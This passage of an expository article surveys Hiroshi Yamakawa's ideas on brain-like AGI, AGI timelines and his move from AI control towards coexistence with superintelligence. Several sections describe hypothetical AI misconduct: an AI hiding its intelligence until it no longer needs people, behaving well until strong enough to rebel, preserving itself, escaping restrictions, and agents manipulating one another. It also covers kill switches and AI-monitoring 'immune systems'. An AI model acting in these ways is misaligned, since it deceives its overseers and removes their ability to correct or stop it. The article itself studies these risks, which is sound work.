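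He gave it five possible roles. As an explainer, it would be a simulator from which other superintelligences could learn how people think. As a messenger, it would put those superintelligences' reasoning into terms people understand. It could also preserve human culture, succeed humanity as a kind of descendant, and argue among superintelligences for the survival and welfare of living people.

The argument depends on what Yamakawa calls brain-based interpretability. Engineers don't decide what each internal signal in a large language model means before training it, so they have to work this out afterwards. In software built from the brain reference architecture, each signal corresponds to a known type of neuron and has an intended meaning. Yamakawa thinks people could therefore recognise states such as pain or empathy in the program by comparing it with the nervous system.

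Yamakawa wants to be ready to convert the earliest AGI into a brain-like form, whichever project builds it, so WBAI now has to produce the design data before that AGI exists. He did not explain in the article how the conversion would work, and it looks difficult. In November 2025, Taniguchi was still asking how researchers could match large language models to the brain reference architecture, and whether they could make the models more like a human brain.

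Yamakawa and Yoshimasa Tawatsuji returned to the subject in "The Enduring Value of Human Brain-morphic AGI in the Era of Universal Intelligence: Experiential Understanding and Partial Knowability", published in the March 2026 issue of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence's journal, *Artificial Intelligence* (Vol. 41, No. 2). The title presents brain-like AGI as still valuable in an age of more general intelligence, rather than as the quickest route there. The subtitle fits the 2024 argument that a brain-like machine could understand human experience and that people could partly understand the machine.

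### Would a brain-like AGI have human values?

In 2017 Yamakawa thought it would be easier to give an AI human behaviour and values if it resembled the human brain. His own example of the basal ganglia provides the best reason to doubt this. The circuit calculates how far the reward differed from the expectation, but it doesn't determine what counts as a reward. The same components would learn to seek food, praise or control of a computer network, depending on what the designers connected to the reward input.

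People also have very different values despite having much the same brain structure, and some are cruel. Their values come partly from upbringing and from having a body that gets hungry and hurt, and a circuit map records neither. WBAI's map is also weakest for the amygdala, the brainstem and other structures beneath the cortex, where the data comes mainly from rodents. These regions may matter most because they play a large part in emotion and motivation.

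Yamakawa has partial answers. He expects the machine that preserves human culture to have values close to ours and a body, possibly a virtual one. In the 2021 paper he suggested using knowledge of human cognitive disorders to deal with problematic behaviour in brain-inspired AI, so he did not assume that such an AI would always behave well. In April 2025 he called for papers on interpretability, ethical alignment and safety for a conference session named "Toward Safe Brain-Inspired AI" (Yamakawa, 2025, *Invitation to Submit*). The need for such a session suggests that a brain-like structure does not make an AI safe by itself.

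His better reply is that interpretability could be useful even if the values turn out badly, because people might notice the problem in time. This depends on the components performing the functions assigned to them in the diagrams. Yamakawa himself warned that learning components drift from their design, and the diagrams are only hypotheses. A go-between that people misread could be worse than none, because they would trust it to tell them what a superintelligence intends. The comparisons with brain activity in BITS are a way to look for such errors, but they would have to work on a system far larger than any the group has built.

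### The 2030 date beside the forecasts of late 2026

The 2030 date that WBAI's members got by averaging their estimates was earlier than those in most surveys at the time. By late 2026, several prominent people in AI expected some form of AGI even sooner. The Free Press Journal reported that Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years (*'It's Soon'*, October 2026). Digg reported that Shane Legg, another DeepMind founder, gave "minimal AGI" a 65% chance of arriving before 2028 (*Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*, November 2026).

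In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel moved his forecast much earlier after rapid advances in mathematics. The researcher Ege Erdil was more cautious in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published the same month.

| Person | What they expect | When |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | "Minimal AGI" | 65% chance before 2028 |
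| Hassabis | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Patel | AI that matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | An intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% chance before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

These forecasts are about different things. Legg's term suggests the lowest standard of the five. Hassabis has proposed testing whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, which almost no human could do. Erdil's 2040 date is for full automation, which goes well beyond WBAI's goal of a machine about as capable as a person. It therefore does not contradict human-level AGI by 2030. Legg and Hassabis help run a company that is trying to build AGI, and may be optimistic for some of the same reasons as WBAI's members were.

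Even with that discount, 2030 is now a plausible date for human-level AGI, but not for the brain-like AGI that WBAI plans to build by then. The recent advances behind the shorter forecasts came from large general models that were not built from a brain reference architecture. If one of these models reaches human level by 2030, WBAI's date will have been about right, even though its method did not produce the result.

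WBAI's best chance of finishing on time may depend on such a model. An AI that can do the work of neuroscientists and programmers could draw the missing component diagrams and write the software much faster than a small group of researchers. But it would still lack some facts about the human brain. Yamakawa wrote in 2021 that neuroscience was far from supplying the circuit data he ideally wanted, and some of that data can come only from new brain measurements.

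## How Yamakawa's view of safety work changed, 2015 to 2026

Yamakawa talked publicly about the dangers of advanced AI long before he began planning for a superintelligence that people could not control. In August 2015, he told Ono that even a simple goal could make an AI dangerous, an argument he took from the American researcher Steve Omohundro. An AI whose only goal is to win at chess cannot win once someone switches it off. It may therefore copy itself to other computers and look for more processing power, and it could become hostile to people if that would help it win.

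Yamakawa thought a superintelligence was unlikely to destroy humanity, but that the damage would be too great to ignore even a small chance of it. To reduce the risk, he drew on Nick Bostrom's recommendations to design an AI's values carefully and contain it. He said researchers could probably make the risk small enough if they worked out how to control AI before it surpassed people.

He also expected people to stay in charge afterwards. In a vision he wrote in July 2015 and later shared with the Future of Life Institute, he described a society of augmented people and public AIs under a superintelligence. He wrote that no human could fully understand this society, but "humans can control its basic directions".

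By 2017 Yamakawa thought safety work was urgent. The computer scientist Andrew Ng had compared worrying about AI safety to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. When the Future of Life Institute asked Yamakawa about this comparison, he answered that it was not "at all too early" to act. He blamed complacency on normalcy bias, people's tendency to assume that things will stay all right because they have been so far.

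His proposals still relied on control. At a government forum in Tokyo that March, he had suggested a kill switch for AI that runs over the internet. He expected governments, companies and bodies such as the United Nations to control AI "in its entirety", with some AIs monitoring others. His concern predated the boom in generative AI, since ChatGPT came out more than five years later.

### Why more actors mean more risk

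Yamakawa's main argument in 2017 was about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent loss, and it did not require an AI to turn against people. He compared early humans to people with bamboo spears in a large field, who could hardly kill everyone, and modern humans to people in a small room who have each been given a bomb. Ten people can watch one another, but ten billion are too many for anyone to trust. In his view, AI adds to the danger by making powerful weapons easier to develop, and AIs may themselves become decision-makers able to destroy humanity.

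He suggested calculating a "half-life" for humanity, the time after which its chance of having survived falls to one half. As an example he mentioned 10 million people who could each press a "big red button", but he did not say how likely each was to press it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so in any year:

yearly risk ≈ 10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 0.01, or 1%

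half-life ≈ ln 2 ÷ 0.01 ≈ 69 years

Other invented figures give very different results.

| People with a button | Yearly chance that each presses it | Yearly risk | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in a billion | 0.1% | 693 years |
| 10 million | 1 in a billion | 1% | 69 years |
| 100 million | 1 in a billion | 9.5% | 7 years |
| 10 million | 1 in 100 million | 9.5% | 7 years |

Nobody can estimate the yearly chance per person to within a factor of ten, so the half-life could be 7 years or 700. The calculation also assumes that people act independently and that nobody stops them. If others prevented nine out of ten attempts, the half-life would rise from 69 years to 693. Yamakawa recognised that such factors complicate the calculation and said he was "not sure how valuable it would be". Still, the argument shows that humanity becomes less safe as the number of capable actors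 grows, unless defences improve or each actor becomes less dangerous.

This argument later gave him a reason to want superintelligence as well as to fear it. If technology keeps giving more people the means to destroy the world, halting AI would not make humanity safe, but a benevolent superintelligence might prevent a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic.

### The 2024 scenarios and post-singularity symbiosis

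In *Investigating Alternative Futures* (2024), Yamakawa drew a flowchart of what could happen between people and superintelligence. He first published it in Japanese in November 2023 and posted an English version the following January. He assumed that competition between companies and between countries would make the race to build superintelligence very hard to stop, and wrote that there was no foolproof way to control superintelligence.

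Yamakawa did think people might keep control for a while, because an AI would need them, perhaps for decades, to run chip factories and supply materials. But an AI that understood this dependence might pretend to be less intelligent than it was until it could manage without people.

Once human control ends, the result depends on the AI's own ethics. Yamakawa's flowchart has five possible worlds, and he considered only two of them fairly desirable for humanity: one where things stay roughly as they are, and one where a benevolent superintelligence looks after life on Earth. A third is a disaster for humanity. In the remaining two, the AI is benevolent but concludes that life inevitably involves suffering, so it gently reduces births until humanity dies out.

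Yamakawa's main reason to hope that a superintelligence would be benevolent comes from the philosopher Alan Gewirth. Gewirth argued that anyone who pursues goals needs freedom and certain abilities, and so claims a right to them. Every other agent can make the same claim for the same reason, so a rational agent should respect other agents' freedom too. The last step is doubtful, because a superintelligence could understand that people value their freedom and still not care, especially if they could neither help nor harm it. Yamakawa expected an AI to eventually override any human-centred ethics in favour of its own survival.

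Yamakawa recommended guiding superintelligence while people could still understand it. He also thought people might have to deploy an AI that fitted humanity's main values reasonably well, instead of waiting for perfect control.

In June 2024 he turned this into a research programme called post-singularity symbiosis (PSS). *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches* (Yamakawa, 2024) based it on three premises. The first is that superintelligence beyond human control will very probably arrive, because the technology is advancing and development is hard to stop. The second is that a superintelligence that survives will want to preserve its software and the hardware it runs on. The third is that, given the first two, people should look for ways to adapt while keeping as many of their present values as they can. This last premise is an aim, so someone could accept it while rejecting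 the two predictions.

PSS researchers would study how a superintelligence might think, look for ways to influence it, and prepare human society to live alongside it. Some of the proposed work is peaceful, such as simulating many AIs to see whether they learn to cooperate. But Yamakawa had not given up on coercion. He also suggested studying electromagnetic weapons that could disable a superintelligence, and bluffing it about how many kill switches people had, though he warned that such measures could destroy trust between the two sides.

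Other work from 2024 goes further in treating AI as a partner. In the Niigata article, Yamakawa proposed mutual alignment because he thought existing work on AI alignment (trying to make AI pursue the goals people intend) treated superintelligence as a tool instead of a holder of rights. In *Strategic Approaches to Guiding Superintelligence Ethics*, Yamakawa and Hayashi (2024) looked for ways to encourage a superintelligence to develop its own altruistic ethics, which might last after it left human control.

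### What he has said about timing since 2022

Since 2022, the closest Yamakawa has come to a dated forecast is a statement about superintelligence, not AGI. In August, Yamakawa (2024) wrote in *Sustainability of Digital Life Form Societies* that rapid progress was expected to make superintelligence a reality "within the next decade" (by about 2034). He gave no probability. The table lists this with his other statements from that year, including one from a July preprint in which he asked how long AI would need people to keep its hardware running (Yamakawa, 2024).

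| Date in 2024 | Subject | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| January | AGI | Many people are starting to believe it could arrive as early as 2030 |
| January | Superintelligence after AGI | Could follow within a few months to years |
| June | Superintelligence | May take more than 100 years |
| July | AI that needs no human help to maintain itself | Could take more than a century with current technology, but less if people help |
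| August | Superintelligence | Expected within the next decade |

The June and August statements are consistent. In June he was listing circumstances in which PSS research might prove unnecessary, and he could think a century's delay possible while expecting superintelligence much sooner. Raising that possibility is still a change of tone from 2017, when he said WBAI was not telling people AGI would take 100 years.

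The July estimate is about a different event, and Yamakawa produced it by using large language models to assess how difficult the necessary technologies would be. If the estimate and the August statement are both right, a superintelligence could depend on people for many decades. That would give people some bargaining power, although the superintelligence might also shorten the period of dependence.

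In his January statement about 2030, Yamakawa described what other people believed. He did not say that he shared this belief or connect it with WBAI's target. He supported the statement with an August 2023 survey of 22 AI experts, but only 8 of them recognised the potential of AGI, so the survey is poor evidence that the belief was widespread. He may have been more specific in the press. The University of Tokyo's *Publications* page lists items by him in the *Asahi Shimbun* in 2023 and 2024, and on the ABEMA news programme in May 2024.

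By August 2025, Yamakawa was saying that the world should prepare for human-level AI to arrive relatively early. He also thought the remaining technical barriers gave people valuable time to prepare.

### From research to a movement

The AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), a Tokyo organisation, gave this work an institutional base. Yamakawa listed ALIGN among his affiliations in August 2024, and his profile on the forum LessWrong identifies him as a director. He remained chair of WBAI, which promotes AGI, while helping to run ALIGN, which works on AGI's risks. In March 2025 he and his colleagues held a PSS workshop at AAAI-25, a large AI conference in Pennsylvania.

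In February 2025 Yamakawa set out a broader plan in *Proposing Human Survival Strategy based on the NAIA Vision*. The NAIA ("Necessary Alliance for Intelligence Advancement") would be an organisation that acts as humanity's point of contact with advanced AIs. He gave no date for the arrival of such AIs, but thought it highly possible that AI would gain power beyond human control.

The plan depends on what he calls the benevolent convergence hypothesis, the idea that some advanced AIs may come to hold benevolent values under certain conditions. He presented it as unproven. Even if it is true, there may be a dangerous period before an AI develops those values. An AI has a practical reason to protect people while it needs them to maintain its hardware. If that need ends before the AI develops an ethical reason to protect them, it has no reason to keep them alive.

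To close the gap, Yamakawa wanted researchers to speed up the development of AI ethics through "emergent machine ethics", in which AIs work out rules of cooperation by interacting with one another and their environment. He also wanted people to continue alignment and monitoring in moderation. He feared that too many restrictions would give an AI a reason to escape them, and that too few would let rogue AIs multiply. Basic safeguards, such as a ban on large-scale harm, would stay fixed. He drew curves for how an AI's willingness to preserve humanity might change over time, but had no data behind them, so the plan gives no way to determine how much restriction is too much.

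Yamakawa made the case to the public in June 2025 with *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto*. Signatories endorse the belief that humanity's best route to a sustainable future is for people, AIs and other intelligences to live together and protect one another's well-being. In the announcement, he wrote that "time is limited" and that AI's progress was exposing the limits of human control. He recommended building good relations with the most advanced AIs and encouraging them to respect other forms of intelligence. Early signatories included Roman Yampolskiy, an American computer scientist known for arguing that people cannot control superintelligence.

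Yamakawa went further in a talk that July. According to the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*, written by the event's staff, he described superintelligence as "an unavoidable reality" and proposed that authority pass from people to joint management and finally to AI. Ten years earlier he had expected people to keep control of society's basic direction.

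In August 2025 he posted *The Necessity of Studying Emergent Machine Ethics Now* on LessWrong. That month he also argued that more and more agents had the power to do great damage, and that people could not control an AI more capable than themselves. He suggested that an AI society would probably allow only about 10 to 100 AIs to make final decisions, because each extra decision-maker adds to the risk that something goes badly wrong. He had made the same argument about people in 2017, using the example of red buttons.

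### An immune system for AI

By February 2026 Yamakawa had accepted Yampolskiy's conclusion that people cannot fully predict, control or monitor sufficiently advanced AI. He estimated that about a third of Yampolskiy's arguments depended on human limits, such as slow thinking and reactions, and would not apply if AIs did the monitoring, but others would still apply. For example, an AI could behave well until it was powerful enough to rebel, or contain a hidden flaw that no inspection could find.

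He therefore proposed an "immune system", a network of AIs that watch one another for unusual behaviour and act together to isolate an offender. It would need to notice trouble soon after it started, but not to predict every threat. He thought even an imperfect system would be much better than none, and he had moderate confidence in the argument. He cited Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, as a warning of how fast trouble could spread. Within days, agents there were manipulating one another faster than people could follow.

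The network's strength depends on how different the monitors are. If each monitor misses half of all deceptions and their mistakes are independent, ten together would miss about one in a thousand, but ten copies of the same model might all miss the same half. Keeping order among AIs also would not necessarily keep people safe, since a peaceful society of AIs could agree to push people aside. Yamakawa acknowledged that what an AI society's survival would mean for humanity was a separate question.

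In 2017 Yamakawa already expected AIs to monitor other AIs, but as part of a system that people controlled. By 2026 he expected the AIs to develop standards as well as enforce them.

### Can coexistence avoid the control problem?

A commenter on the announcement of *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto* objected that equal coexistence with a superintelligence would require solving either alignment or control, because otherwise the AI could do something catastrophic and eventually would. Another commenter, not Yamakawa, replied that the manifesto implies spending more on alignment and control, and that coexistence need not be equal. This commenter added that a superintelligence might turn out to be partly aligned, in which case it would be worth knowing how people could still live well.

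The reply concedes much of the objection, and part of the reply is hard to reconcile with Yamakawa's call for "equal coexistence with AI" in the announcement. His own proposals have a similar difficulty. Either researchers can guide an AI towards ethics that favour people, which is an indirect form of alignment, or people must hope that the AI reaches such ethics by itself.

At the July 2025 talk, someone asked what people could offer AIs. Yamakawa answered that biological societies had developed robustness and redundancy that AIs could use as a reference. But an AI could learn this from records or a small population, without looking after eight billion people.

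The better defence of PSS is that a superintelligence might be only partly aligned with people. A treaty or a reputation for keeping promises might then affect how well people live, whereas PSS would be useless if the superintelligence cared nothing for people and largely unnecessary if it shared their values completely. Nobody knows how likely partial alignment is, so PSS makes more sense as an addition to alignment research than as a replacement. Yamakawa took a similar view in 2024, when he said that PSS would complement existing work and might never be needed.

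### How far AI progress explains the change

Yamakawa has given two reasons for preparing for a loss of control. The first is the speed of AI progress, which he cited in both the PSS proposal and the manifesto. The second is the lack of progress on control. In the August 2024 preprint, he wrote that a decade of discussion had produced no effective solution and that little time might be left. The second reason explains his change of view more directly, because in 2015 he had hoped that researchers would solve the problem before AI surpassed people.

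Yamakawa's papers on life after control began to appear about a year after ChatGPT's release. In a preprint, he wrote that large language models had led many people to expect AGI sooner, but he did not describe them as the cause of his own change of view. His view may have begun to shift earlier, since he cited his own 2018 work in the same preprint when he wrote that AI was becoming too powerful and complex for people to govern.

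His values may also have made the change easier. In 2017 he told the Future of Life Institute that, in his very personal view, intelligence itself was what deserved to survive, and that AI could be one of the forms that carried it into space. Someone who believes this has less to lose from a future led by AI than someone who cares only about human survival.

### Attitudes to the risk in Japan

Yamakawa described three common attitudes to superintelligence in the 2024 scenarios. Some people welcome AI as a companion and may overlook its dangers. Others see it as an enemy, so they stay alert but have no vision of living alongside it. A third group is indifferent because they think superintelligence is far off or don't expect it to affect their lives. They may panic when the risks become obvious. He added that people who believe superintelligence is impossible tend to be optimistic about its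 risks, and that AI developers may use this optimism to avoid paying for safety.

These categories fit some of his other remarks about Japan, though he did not apply them to the country himself. He linked the first attitude to polytheistic cultures. In 2017 he had said that Japanese people distinguish less sharply between living things and machines because of the traditional belief that spirits dwell in everything, and mentioned friendly robots in Japanese comics such as Astro Boy. He also thought the literal Japanese translation of "existential risk" might be hard for people to understand. Together with low awareness that AGI is feasible, these factors would help explain why a country might do little about the risk, though that is an inference from general remarks.

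By 2025 Yamakawa was presenting the same tradition as an advantage, writing in the manifesto's announcement that Japan's habit of welcoming robots as companions gave it something distinctive to offer the world. The Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter report lists reasons the manifesto was slow to gain support. Hitoshi Matsubara, an AI researcher and early signatory, thought that people in Christian cultures found it hard to accept AI as an equal. Employees of AI companies could not easily endorse the manifesto because their employers officially describe AI as a tool.

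Another obstacle was the belief that AI would surpass people too quickly for them to build a relationship with it. In 2017 Yamakawa himself had predicted that the jump would take days or months. In August 2025 he called a sudden handover from one AI version to the next unrealistic, because giving a new version full authority at once would be too risky.
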